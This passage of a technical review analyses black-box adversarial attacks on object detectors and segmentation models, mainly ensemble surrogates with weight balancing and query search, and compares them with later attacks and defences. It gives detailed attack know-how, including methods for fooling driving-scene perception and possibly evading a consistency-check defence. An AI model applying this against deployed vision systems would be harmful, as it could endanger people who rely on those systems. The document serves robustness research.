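The equal-weight pair probably does poorly because YOLOv3 is a poor surrogate. YOLOv3 supplies nearly all of the unweighted loss, so the attack is close to one on YOLOv3 alone, which Cai, Tan and Asif do not report. If that attack also transfers to about 10% of victims, YOLOv3 is a much weaker surrogate than Faster R-CNN for these five victims. A balanced pair that only matches Faster R-CNN would then be less disappointing, because an attacker who does not know in advance which surrogate is better would get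 nearly the better surrogate's result without having to guess.

The comparison is cleaner beyond two surrogates because every ensemble had the same query limit. The third model added 8.7 points to the mean, the fourth 8.9 and the fifth 1.4. The last gain is too small to tell from chance, and the rate on Libra R-CNN fell slightly. Five models may be close to the useful maximum, or SSD, an old one-stage detector, may just contribute little. The researchers added the models in only one order, so each model's contribution depends on which ones were already in the ensemble.

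The gains do not follow the detector families in a simple way either. FCOS is anchor-free, unlike the first two surrogates, and Grid R-CNN is a two-stage detector like Faster R-CNN, yet they added about the same amount. On Libra R-CNN, the two-stage victim, Grid R-CNN added 9 points and FCOS 5, as one might expect if resemblance to the victim helps. But Grid R-CNN also added more than FCOS on DETR, which resembles neither.

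Larger ensembles might help because a perturbation that misleads five balanced surrogates transfers better, or because the search has more useful directions to move in. With five queries the attacker can adjust at most two weights, so the first explanation seems more likely for ensembles of four or five. The success rates of three, four and five balanced detectors without any queries are missing, so it is unclear how much of the 68% a pure transfer attack would achieve.

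The ensemble-size experiment covers only one dataset and the smallest budget. At budget 30 the pair with search already reached 76%, which leaves less room for a third or fourth model to help. Larger ensembles may help more on COCO, where the pair did worse.

The supplement describes a vanishing attack, which has an easier goal, on another detector, ATSS. With the same five surrogates, the attack lowered mAP from 0.54 to 0.00 within ten queries. The code page of Cai, Tan and Asif also shows video clips of the five-surrogate attack, run frame by frame against RetinaNet. In one clip jets disappear from the detections, and in another the detector labels cars as cows. Cai, Tan and Asif give no success rate for the clips.

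### How the single surrogate used its queries

The comparison between one surrogate and two is fair only if both attacks had the same number of attempts. The table of ensemble sizes gives a limit of five queries for every row, but weight search does nothing with a single surrogate, because only the ratios between weights matter. Cai, Tan and Asif state that a single surrogate gets no weight search in the segmentation experiments. They do not say whether the same holds for detectors, and the instructions for their code give no setting for a single surrogate there.

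The attacker either sent one image, sent the same image five times, which is equivalent, or continued PGD from the previous image on each new attempt. In the last case, the attack had up to five times as many steps and the victim model received five different images.

The success rates on Faster R-CNN itself help to decide between these. With Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate, the attack produced the target label on 74.7% of images. With the balanced pair, it did so on 71.1% without search and 86.0% with search. An attack with five rounds of PGD on Faster R-CNN alone should mislead it at least as often as an attack that also has to mislead YOLOv3. But 74.7% is much closer to the result without search, which suggests that the single surrogate got one attempt with the ordinary number of steps.

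The attacks with search, however, may well have had extra steps. Search raised the success rates on both surrogates, although raising one surrogate's weight should help the attack on that surrogate and hurt it on the other, since the same pixel changes must fool both. Starting from equal weights, search raised the rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 61.4% and on YOLOv3 from 91.5% to 99.4%. Starting from balanced weights, it raised the rate on YOLOv3 from 85.7% to 96.9%, and the rate on Faster R-CNN also rose.

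This is the pattern to expect if each new image started from the last perturbation and PGD steps accumulated, or if the researchers counted a surrogate as misled whenever any of the five images misled it. Cai, Tan and Asif do not say where PGD starts in each round.

The jump from 29% with one surrogate to 49% with two therefore has up to three causes:

- The victim saw as many as five different images instead of one.
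- PGD may have run for longer.
- The victim's answers guided the choice of weights.

A single surrogate could also have benefited from more images and more steps. The attacker could make five different images on Faster R-CNN, either by saving the image at several points during a long PGD run or by starting from several random perturbations, and send all five. This would show how much of the 20-point gain comes from the second surrogate. Cai, Tan and Asif do not report such a test.

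In classifier tests by Liu, Guo and Gao, extra gradient computations did not improve transfer, which suggests that more steps alone would not close the gap. However, those tests did not involve changing an object's label in a detector's output, and sending five different images could still succeed more often than sending one. A second surrogate added nothing when both attacks sent one image, and at most 20 points when the two-surrogate attack had five queries and the single-surrogate attack probably had one.

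### Other pairs and stronger single attacks

Cai, Tan and Asif also replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR and kept Faster R-CNN. At budget 20 on VOC, the average success rate was 9% with equal weights and no search, 37% with search only, 41% with balancing only and 72% with both, compared with 67% for the original pair with both. The pattern is the same for the two pairs, so the benefit does not depend on YOLOv3's unusually large loss.

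The imbalance was even worse for this pair. With equal weights, the attack misled Deformable DETR on 69.5% of images and Faster R-CNN on 8.5%. Balancing raised these rates to 80.5% and 68%. Nearly all of the victims' scores in this experiment are multiples of half a percent, which suggests that it used about 200 images instead of 500. The standard error would then be around 3 points per victim, so the new pair's 4-point lead may be due to chance.

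The same supplement lists results for a zero-query attack that Cai and other colleagues published in 2022. It uses a single surrogate and sends the victim one image. At budget 20, it succeeded on 44% of images for RetinaNet, 51% for Libra R-CNN and 53% for FoveaBox. The balanced pair of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 succeeded on 41%, 50% and 45% without queries, and on 67%, 74% and 68% with search. By these figures, one surrogate can match or beat a balanced pair when neither attack gets feedback.

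The comparison is not like for like, because Cai, Tan and Asif copied the zero-query figures from the earlier publication. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the zero-query attack first estimates which objects and labels are most likely to yield a success and then attacks those. This is easier than having to relabel a random object. Still, plain PGD on Faster R-CNN is probably not the strongest single-surrogate attack, so the ensemble's lead over a strong one may be smaller than the table of ensemble sizes suggests.

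### Work since 2023

Little later work seems to have followed up on ensemble attacks on detectors under a pixel budget. Most later attacks compute either faint, image-wide perturbations on a single model or visible patterns on several models.

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, used one surrogate at a time and newer detectors, including five sizes of YOLOv8. Their attack follows the gradient of the detector's loss but changes pixels only inside the predicted boxes. It stops when the image reaches a chosen distortion or enough detections have failed. The attack aims to make the detector miss or mislabel objects in any way, which is easier than making it produce one chosen label.

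On COCO, perturbations made on YOLOv8n, the smallest version, lowered the mean mAP (again a simple average) of Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and the transformer-based Swin-T from 27.8 to 13.8. Perturbations made on the largest, YOLOv8x, lowered it to 5.8. The choice of single surrogate thus made a large difference. Cai, Tan and Asif tried only Faster R-CNN as a single surrogate, so their results don't show how an ensemble compares with the best available single model.

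Pham and colleagues did not fix a maximum change per pixel, though, which makes their result hard to interpret. They measure distortion as one minus the correlation between the clean and the perturbed image. For one picture of a bear, fooling the smallest YOLOv8 took a distortion of 0.0004, and fooling the largest, YOLOv8x, took 0.056. Perturbations made on YOLOv8x may transfer better because the model is a better surrogate or because they are stronger. The table of transfer results lists no distortions that would settle this. A fixed pixel budget would mostly rule out the second explanation, which is one reason to prefer such budgets when comparing surrogates.

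A single surrogate can also work very well against a closely related victim. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, which used ResNet-50 backbones for both models, an attack crafted on Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object, from 19.8 to 1.5. The attack in the other direction was weaker, lowering the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 30.2 to 8.8. An ensemble can add little when the attacker has a surrogate this similar to the victim, but a black-box attacker cannot count on having one.

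These results are hard to combine into one estimate of the gain because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, studies of attacks on detectors differ in their models, datasets, success measures, attacked classes and query limits. Even on the same detector, mAP covers every object, while the success rate for relabelling covers only one. This difference matters when reading the only later figure Yahn quotes for the 2023 method, a fall in DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 34.9 in the evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues.

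The 2026 papers that do use ensembles study attacks without a pixel budget. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), a clothing pattern computed on Deformable DETR, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN fooled nine other detectors more often than a pattern computed on YOLOv9 alone. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), patches computed on YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN lowered mAP further than patches computed on any two of them. The researchers nevertheless chose YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because a third model greatly increased the computation needed for optimization.

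## Experiments on segmentation models

Weight balancing accounted for much of the attacks' success on detectors because the surrogates' losses differed so widely. Segmentation models usually train with the same loss, cross-entropy averaged over the pixels, so experiments on them come closer to measuring the effect of extra surrogates and queries alone.

### The test

Cai, Tan and Asif took all their segmentation models from the public library MMSegmentation. The four victims were PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each with a ResNet-50 and a deeper ResNet-101 backbone. The surrogate ensemble started with FCN, then added UPerNet, PSANet, GCNet, ANN and EncNet in that order, all with ResNet-50 backbones. No victim was used as a surrogate. The test images came from the validation sets of Cityscapes (500 images, 19 categories) and VOC 2012 (1,449 images, 21 categories). The perturbation budget was 8 and the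 query limit was 20.

When the surrogates share a loss function, the balancing formula changes their weights little. If two surrogates have losses of 3 and 4, their weights are 1.17 and 0.88, so one counts a third more than the other. For Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, the ratio was about 60. Cai, Tan and Asif say that balancing matters less here for this reason, but they report no runs without it, so its effect on segmentation models is unmeasured.

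### Untargeted attacks

The table shows the victims' mIoU in percent after an untargeted attack. Each figure is the average for PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on the given backbone, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The single surrogate is FCN.

| Surrogates | Queries | Cityscapes, ResNet-50 | Cityscapes, ResNet-101 | VOC, ResNet-50 | VOC, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 78.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 78.6 |
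| 1 | 0 | 3.9 | 8.5 | not reported | 38.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.1 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 35.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 24.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 21.3 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 17.8 |

On Cityscapes, a single FCN surrogate without queries already reduced the four victims' mIoU from 77–79% to between 3% and 10%, leaving little room for improvement. Adding UPerNet weakened the attack on three of the four victims, and on the ResNet-50 victims six surrogates without queries only matched FCN alone. Queries lowered the scores further, but a street-scene model with an mIoU of 4% is about as unusable as one with 1%.

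The main results table in the 2023 paper makes a single surrogate look much worse than it does in the FCN figures, which appear only in the supplement. In the table's baseline rows, attacks made on PSPNet-Res50 or DeepLabV3-Res50 leave the ResNet-101 victims at 22 to 26%. An attacker who started with FCN would have had far less reason to build an ensemble.

VOC models are harder to attack, and every added surrogate made the attack on them stronger. Without queries, going from one surrogate to six lowered the mIoU of the ResNet-101 victims from 39% to 24%. Cai, Tan and Asif do not explain why VOC models are so much more robust.

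Queries and surrogates also trade off differently on the two datasets. On Cityscapes, two surrogates with 20 queries beat six surrogates without any. On VOC this held for the ResNet-50 victims (5.0% against 7.0%) but not for the ResNet-101 victims. Six surrogates without queries brought those down to 24.5%, and two with 20 queries only to 28.0%. Weight search can only mix the gradients the attacker already has, so if every surrogate uses ResNet-50, perhaps no mixture suits a ResNet-101 victim well. Using ResNet-101 surrogates brought these victims down to about 4%, which fits that explanation.

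### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks leave much more room for improvement. In the hard task described earlier, the attack tries to give the largest category in the scene its least likely label. The table shows the pixel success ratio (PSR) on Cityscapes as a percentage, so higher numbers here mean a stronger attack.

| Surrogates | Model added | Queries | PSPNet-Res50 | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabV3-Res50 | DeepLabV3-Res101 |
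|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCN | 0 | 39.2 | 10.2 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
| 2 | UPerNet | 0 | 52.2 | 12.3 | 48.0 | 10.6 |
| 3 | PSANet | 0 | 43.2 | 11.3 | 42.1 | 9.9 |
| 4 | GCNet | 0 | 51.4 | 26.1 | 49.1 | 17.4 |
| 5 | ANN | 0 | 52.2 | 23.9 | 51.8 | 16.1 |
| 2 | UPerNet | 20 | 84.0 | 51.8 | 82.7 | 47.0 |
| 3 | PSANet | 20 | 88.9 | 64.6 | 85.6 | 60.9 |
| 4 | GCNet | 20 | 91.5 | 64.3 | 87.2 | 63.9 |
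| 5 | ANN | 20 | 92.9 | 69.1 | 89.0 | 69.7 |

Against PSPNet-Res50, the PSR rose from 39% with one surrogate to 52% with five, and to 93% after 20 queries. Two surrogates did as well as five on this victim. Adding PSANet to the ensemble weakened the attack on all four victims. Adding GCNet then doubled the PSR on PSPNet-Res101, and adding ANN lowered it slightly.

An extra model can hurt, and the reason may be that the attacker still has only 8 levels per pixel value to work with, so a third surrogate makes the other two harder to fool. When PSANet joined the ensemble, the PSR on FCN fell from 84.6% to 79.6% and on UPerNet from 89.3% to 85.5%, even with 20 queries. Transfer to the victims still improved with queries, so adding a model seems worthwhile only if the attacker can then adjust the ensemble weights.

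When the attack used queries, larger ensembles nearly always did better, and they helped most where the attack was weakest. Going from two surrogates to five added 9 points on PSPNet-Res50 and 23 on DeepLabV3-Res101.

In one published example, an attacker with two surrogates tries to make PSPNet-Res50 label the road in an image as building. The first attempt relabels 67% of the road pixels, and after 20 queries the figure is 99.8%.

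Some of this improvement may come from running PGD for longer, as on the detectors, rather than from the choice of weights. The attack on FCN alone produced the target label on 69.5% of FCN's pixels. The attack on FCN and UPerNet together, with 20 queries, reached 84.6% on FCN, although it had to mislead a second model too. Cai, Tan and Asif again report no control with fixed weights, so the increase from 52% to 93% is an upper limit on what choosing the weights adds.

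They also had no earlier targeted attack to compare with, because they believed theirs was the first on black-box segmentation models, so they compared only their untargeted attacks with earlier work.

### A stronger attack on one surrogate

That comparison is with the dynamic-scale attack, which Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*. It uses one surrogate and no queries, and differs from ordinary PGD only in that it randomly resizes the image at each step.

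The attack resizes images because segmentation models look for objects at several sizes at once, and different models do so in different ways. A perturbation that works at one image size can fail at another. When Gu and colleagues made a perturbation on PSPNet-Res50 by the plain method, the model's mIoU fell to 2% at the original size but was still 64% when they shrank the image by half. Random resizing during the attack lowered the half-size mIoU to 22%.

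In the notation used for PGD earlier, the update for an untargeted attack becomes

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(\delta^{t} + \lambda \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}\left(f(\psi_s(x+\delta^{t})),\, \psi_s(y)\right)\right)\right)$$

- $s$ is a scaling factor that the attacker draws anew at each step, anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5.
- $\psi_s$ resizes the image, and the map of correct labels along with it, by that factor.

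Random resizing also makes it useful to run the attack for longer. On segmentation models with a ResNet backbone, the plain attack transferred best after about five steps and then began to overfit to its surrogate. With random resizing, transfer was still improving after 10,000 steps, though Gu and colleagues used 1,000 for their main results.

The next table compares their results with those of the six-surrogate ensemble, in mIoU (%). An asterisk marks cases where the victim and the surrogate are the same model, so the attacker has full access.

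| Dataset | Victim | Dynamic scale, PSPNet-Res50 | Dynamic scale, DeepLabV3-Res50 | Six surrogates, no queries | Six surrogates, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | PSPNet-Res50 | 0.8* | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet-Res101 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3-Res50 | 1.4 | 0.6* | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Cityscapes | DeepLabV3-Res101 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| VOC | PSPNet-Res50 | 2.1* | 2.3 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
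| VOC | PSPNet-Res101 | 16.1 | 12.3 | 24.3 | 18.1 |
| VOC | DeepLabV3-Res50 | 2.6 | 2.2* | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| VOC | DeepLabV3-Res101 | 18.6 | 13.6 | 24.6 | 17.6 |

Excluding cases with full access to the victim, the ensemble with queries is clearly stronger than the dynamic-scale attack against the two Cityscapes ResNet-101 victims and slightly stronger against the ResNet-50 ones. On VOC, the dynamic-scale attack is stronger against the ResNet-101 victims. It reduced them to 12 to 14% with a single DeepLabV3-Res50 surrogate, compared with about 18% for six surrogates and 20 queries.

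The 27 to 29% improvement on VOC that Cai, Tan and Asif emphasize is for the ResNet-50 victims. It amounts to 0.6 points of mIoU, on models that both attacks had already wrecked.

The comparison is also uneven because the attacks were tested on different victim models. The dynamic-scale figures in the 2023 paper exactly match those of Gu and colleagues, so they come from the earlier publication. Gu and colleagues trained their own models, which had a clean mIoU of only 63 to 65% on Cityscapes, compared with 77 to 79% for the models the ensemble attacked.

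Liu and colleagues' victims were more accurate than those of Gu and colleagues, but they may have been easier to attack. Plain PGD from DeepLabV3-Res50 brought their MMSegmentation models down to 11% (PSPNet-Res101) and 15% (DeepLabV3-Res101). The plain attack by Gu and colleagues, from a surrogate of the same design, left both of their victims at about 22%. If the victims explain this difference, they also explain some of the ensemble's lead on Cityscapes. On VOC, the clean scores in the two papers are within about two points of each other, so the result there is somewhat easier to trust, and it favours the single surrogate.

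An attacker with limited time should probably improve the attack before collecting more models. On the ResNet-101 victims from VOC, random resizing cut the mIoU from 37–39% to 16–19% with PSPNet-Res50 as the surrogate, while adding five models to FCN, without queries, cut it from 39% to 24%. The choice of surrogate mattered about as much. A plain attack from DeepLabV3-Res50 alone cut the mIoU to 22–23%, slightly lower than all six surrogates did without queries. Cai, Tan and Asif could not use DeepLabV3-Res50 as a surrogate because it was one of their victims.

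An attacker could combine the two methods, though. Resizing changes only the PGD step, so it would fit inside the ensemble attack, with each surrogate's loss computed on the resized image. Neither paper tests this combination. It would take more computation, since 1,000 steps on six models for each of 20 queries requires 120,000 gradients per image. Gu and colleagues note that their attack already transfers well after 200 steps, which would reduce the total to 24,000.

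### One perturbation for two tasks

A car or robot may run a detector and a segmentation model on the same camera image, and an attacker might want to mislead both. Cai, Tan and Asif tested targeted attacks of this kind on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, against the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation model PSPNet-Res50.

They made perturbations with three sets of surrogates. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 misled RetinaNet more often as the number of queries increased, but had little effect on PSPNet. Those from FCN and UPerNet misled PSPNet but almost never misled RetinaNet. With all four surrogates in one ensemble, a single perturbation reached success rates of 60 to 70% on both victims at a query budget of 10, close to what the specialized ensembles achieved on their own tasks. At a query budget of 20, both rates exceeded 80%.

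In one example, the perturbed image makes RetinaNet detect a car as a traffic light and makes PSPNet label the same region as a traffic light. Such matching attacks need a target label that both models use. The 80 COCO categories and the 19 Cityscapes categories have only about eight in common, most of them vehicles.

The joint ensemble needs no new method, since the attacker adds four losses instead of two. Balancing should matter again here, because the sum combines detector losses with cross-entropy, but Cai, Tan and Asif give no results without it. They also do not say how the search combines feedback from two victim models, for which the best weights may differ.

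Later work supports the finding that the attacker needs surrogates for both tasks. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, PGD on one task's loss had relatively little effect on the other task, but PGD on the sum of the detection and segmentation losses badly degraded both. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used the detector Swin-T and the segmentation model KNet as joint surrogates for physical camouflage, which lowered the scores on both tasks.

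The multi-task paper also proposes a defence that compares the two models' outputs and raises an alarm if they disagree about what is where. The paper's untargeted joint attack still triggered the alarm because the models made different errors. The attack by Cai, Tan and Asif instead pushes both models towards the same wrong label in the same place, which is the kind of agreement this defence checks for. Whether it would avoid the alarm is an open question.

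### Later comparisons and transformer-based models

Two later papers reran the ensemble method, which they call EBAD, and compared it with their own new attacks. Both found it weaker, but neither is a good test of the full method.

*SegTrans* (2025) uses one surrogate. At each step it cuts the image into 16 cells, keeps one random rectangle per cell and blacks out the rest. It does this five times and combines the gradients. This is meant to stop the perturbation from relying on the context of the whole scene, which a different model may use differently. Over 12 combinations of surrogate, victim and dataset, SegTrans lowered the victim's mIoU by an average of 51.6 points, compared with 43.0 for the ensemble, 41.8 for a momentum attack on one surrogate and 29.8 for plain PGD.

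All of these attacks had a budget of 8, but they did not use it equally. *SegTrans* reports peak signal-to-noise ratios between the perturbed and original images, which imply a typical pixel change of about 7.5 levels for SegTrans, about 6 for the momentum attack, and only about 3 for the ensemble and for PGD. The ensemble attack used less than half of its budget, so larger steps might have narrowed the gap. The comparison between the ensemble and PGD is fairer because their changes are about equally large, and the ensemble leads by 13 points.

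The rerun also seems not to have used the victim model's outputs. *SegTrans* describes the method as needing no access to the victim, and the ensemble attack processed about one image per second, which is more consistent with a single round of PGD on two or three models than with 20 rounds.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 rerun is harder to interpret. They gave the ensemble one extra surrogate, GCNet, but the attack performed almost the same as PGD without GCNet. With SegFormer, a transformer, as the main surrogate, the average mIoU of eight convolutional victims was 32.0% under the ensemble attack and 32.1% under PGD. GCNet is convolutional, and in the same paper a plain attack on FCN, another convolutional model, cut most such victims below 5%. If GCNet had contributed a substantial share of the gradient, the convolutional victims' mIoU should have been much lower. Perhaps its weight was close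 to zero. Either way, the result is weak evidence about ensembles in which both models contribute.

Liu and colleagues' own attack took the same eight victim models down to 11.8% on average. It learns a starting perturbation by repeatedly attacking a slightly altered copy of the surrogate and checking the result on GCNet, then runs PGD from there. The attack therefore also used a second model, from a different family, which probably explains some of its advantage.

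Transformer-based victims remain difficult to attack. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, the strongest attack on SETR used SegFormer as the surrogate and lowered mIoU from 78.1% on clean images to 37.5%. SegFormer kept an mIoU of at least 26.6% when the surrogate was convolutional. Cai, Tan and Asif used no transformers in their segmentation experiments, and neither did *SegTrans*. None of these papers tests an ensemble of several transformers and convolutional models with weight search, which is the obvious next experiment.

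Newer segmentation models pose a different problem because they have no fixed list of categories. Models in the SAM (Segment Anything) series outline whatever object the user indicates with a point, a box or a phrase. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) presents an attack that works across all three kinds of prompt and cuts the mIoU on one image dataset from 78.4% to 4.0%. Perturbations made on one SAM model also worked against others in the series, so a single surrogate may again be effective against closely related victim models.

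## Tests on architectures left out of the ensemble

In the 2023 experiments, no victim was also a surrogate in the ensemble used to attack it. This excludes the easiest case, but a victim can still share its backbone, starting weights and training images with a surrogate. The more it shares, the less an attacker can conclude from the result about attacking an unknown model.

### What the detector victims share with the surrogates

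Cai, Tan and Asif name the backbones of their segmentation models but not those of their detectors. Their code page has a script that downloads the detectors but does not name the versions either. However, all the models came from the MMDetection library, which offers only a limited number of versions of each.

MMDetection's *Model Zoo Statistics* lists only one checkpoint (a file of trained weights) for DETR, and its configuration file, *detr r50 8x2 150e coco*, specifies a ResNet-50 backbone. The other four victims have between 3 and 10 checkpoints each, with backbones that include ResNet-50 and larger networks such as ResNet-101. ResNet-50 is the most likely choice for these four because it is the usual default, but this is an inference.

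| Victim | Checkpoints in the library | Backbone | Neck | Training images | Head compared with the surrogates' heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 10 | probably ResNet-50 | feature pyramid | COCO, as for the surrogates | one-stage with anchor boxes, like YOLOv3 and SSD |
| Libra R-CNN | 4 | probably ResNet-50 | balanced feature pyramid | COCO, as for the surrogates | two-stage, a variant of Faster R-CNN |
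| FoveaBox | 8 | probably ResNet-50 | feature pyramid | COCO, as for the surrogates | anchor-free, like FCOS |
| FreeAnchor | 3 | probably ResNet-50 | feature pyramid | COCO, as for the surrogates | RetinaNet's head with a different training rule |
| DETR | 1 | ResNet-50 | none | COCO, as for the surrogates | transformer, unlike any of the five surrogates |

A feature pyramid is a neck that combines the backbone's feature maps at several scales, so the head can detect small and large objects on different maps.

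According to MMDetection's *Benchmark and Model Zoo*, the library trains all its models on COCO's 2017 training images and initializes its PyTorch-style backbones with ImageNet classification weights from one source. DETR's configuration also freezes the backbone's earliest layers during training. If the Faster R-CNN surrogate follows the same recipe, the two models have identical weights in those layers as well as the same design.

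The surrogates' backbones vary more than the victims' do. Among the surrogates, YOLOv3 uses DarkNet-53, according to its MMDetection page, and the original SSD uses VGG-16, an older classifier. No victim is known to have a backbone that every surrogate lacks, so the detector experiments test transfer to new necks and heads. Cai, Tan and Asif could have tested transfer to a new backbone by removing YOLOv3 and SSD from the ensemble and attacking them with the other three surrogates.

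Larger ensembles also make the test easier. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 leave two families uncovered, anchor-free and transformer-based detectors. Adding FCOS as the third surrogate leaves DETR as the only victim from a family outside the ensemble. With five surrogates, the average success rate is 68% over five victims, four of which have a relative in the ensemble, but the rate on DETR is 53%.

### Results for each detector victim

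Cai, Tan and Asif used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates and tested each victim in 24 settings (four versions of the attack, three budgets and two datasets). DETR was the hardest victim to fool in every setting, and FreeAnchor was the easiest, though it tied once with Libra R-CNN.

The next table compares DETR with the average of the other four victims on VOC as the ensemble grows, with a budget of 10 and at most five queries.

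| Ensemble size | Mean success rate on the other four (%) | Success rate on DETR (%) | DETR as a share of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 | 10.6 | 32% |
| 2 | 53.6 | 29.0 | 54% |
| 3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 61% |
| 4 | 70.4 | 49.6 | 70% |
| 5 | 71.3 | 53.2 | 75% |

The rate on DETR rose fivefold, while the rate on the others roughly doubled. All five surrogates are convolutional, so the attacker achieved this without a transformer. This is the best evidence in the 2023 paper that adding surrogates helps against an unfamiliar detector. The gap between DETR and the others narrowed only from 23 percentage points with one surrogate to 18 with five.

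Queries also helped more on DETR. With two balanced surrogates and a budget of 10 queries, search multiplied the success rate by 2.4 on DETR and by 1.7 on the other four models. Without search, the same ensemble was a pure transfer attack and succeeded only 12% of the time on DETR.

DETR's transformer head is the obvious explanation for its resistance, but its lack of a neck is another. In MMDetection, DETR has no neck and uses only the feature map from the backbone's last stage. The other four victims use feature maps at several scales, which may give a perturbation more ways to affect the output. DETR's training could also matter. Its configuration specifies 150 epochs, against 12 in the library's standard schedule, and longer training may move the weights further from the models' shared starting point. Cai, Tan and Asif do not test these explanations.

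Among the four victims with feature pyramids, the type of head predicts little about the attack's success rate. With Faster R-CNN as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded on 31.2% of images against Libra R-CNN, a variant of Faster R-CNN. It succeeded on 31.3% against RetinaNet and 29.8% against FoveaBox, which have quite different heads. One would expect this if most of the transfer came through the backbone, the neck and the training data, but the tests include no victim with a different backbone to confirm it.

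The results for RetinaNet and FreeAnchor make it hard to attribute differences in attack success to architecture. The two detectors differ mainly in the rule that matches anchor boxes to objects during training. In OpenMMLab's source code, FreeAnchor's head is a subclass of RetinaNet's, and all three configuration files in the library's *free anchor* folder have RetinaNet in their names. Yet on COCO at a budget of 20, the full attack succeeded on 65.6% of images against FreeAnchor and 48.5% against RetinaNet. This 17-point gap is as large as the one between RetinaNet and DETR in the same setting.

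Part of the difference may come from the objects, which the researchers drew from each victim's detections. A detector that finds many small or partly hidden objects would get different tasks from one that finds only the clear ones. If two victims use the same backbone, a 17-point gap between them can therefore arise with almost no difference in architecture.

### Adding a relative of the victim

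An attacker who suspects that the victim is transformer-based can include a transformer-based detector in the ensemble. When Cai, Tan and Asif replaced YOLOv3 with Deformable DETR and used balancing and search, the success rate on DETR rose from 48% to 56% at a budget of 20.

The gain is less specific than it looks, because the rate on RetinaNet also rose by 8 points, though the rate on Libra R-CNN fell by 4. The new pair seems to have been tested on only about 200 images, which would put the standard error of the 8-point difference at around 4 points.

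The results are clearer without balancing. The table shows success rates in percent on VOC at a budget of 20, and the average covers the other four victims.

| Version of the attack | DETR, with YOLOv3 | DETR, with Deformable DETR | Other four, with YOLOv3 | Other four, with Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no search | 9.7 | 12.0 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| Search only | 22.5 | 38.5 | 42.8 | 37.1 |
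| Balancing only | 21.6 | 26.5 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| Balancing and search | 48.0 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 75.6 |

With equal weights, one surrogate dominates the attack. When that surrogate was Deformable DETR, the success rate rose on DETR and fell on the other victims, and DETR went from the hardest victim to the easiest. With search only, the rate on DETR rose 16 points while the rate on the others fell 6, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A related surrogate therefore does help against DETR in particular. Balancing hides much of this effect because it gives Faster R-CNN half of the influence, but the balanced attack with search still had the highest success rate on every victim.

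The same runs show that a shared backbone does not guarantee transfer. Deformable DETR has a ResNet-50 backbone in both MMDetection's standard version and the *Model Zoo* of detrex, a library for DETR-type detectors. The attack dominated by Deformable DETR succeeded on only 8% of images against the four victims that probably have the same backbone, while the attack dominated by YOLOv3, which has a DarkNet-53 backbone, succeeded on 19%. The gradient passes through the head and the loss before it reaches the backbone, so the gradients of two detectors with the same backbone can still point in different directions.

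Deformable DETR belongs to the same family as DETR, so with it in the ensemble, the 56% measures how well an attacker does after guessing the victim's family correctly. The 53% from five convolutional surrogates is a better estimate for an attacker who guesses wrong, and that attack had half the perturbation budget.

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, tested transfer in the other direction, from DETR to Faster R-CNN, using untargeted attacks with one surrogate at a time and no queries. The four versions of DETR had ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones, each with and without a change that raises the resolution of the last feature map. The Faster R-CNN had a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. These models let them vary the backbone and the rest of the detector separately, at least for one pair.

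They measured a transfer rate, the drop in the victim's average precision divided by the drop in the surrogate's. With PGD at a budget of 10, perturbations made on the ResNet-50 version of DETR had these transfer rates:

| Victim | What it shares with the surrogate | COCO | KITTI (driving scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR with ResNet-101 | the transformer head | 106% | 96% |
| Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 | the backbone | 55% | 78% |

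Sharing the head helped more than sharing the backbone in both cases, but the gap depends on the attack. With FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, the rates on COCO were 72% and 67%.

A transfer rate can also make an attack look stronger than it is. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 0.553 on clean images, while the DETR surrogate had 0.378. The attack lowered the surrogate's precision by 0.334, or 88%. A transfer rate of 78% means that Faster R-CNN lost 78% as much, about 0.26, which is 47% of its clean precision. The higher transfer rates on KITTI therefore partly reflect the victim's higher clean precision, as Nazeri and colleagues suspect.

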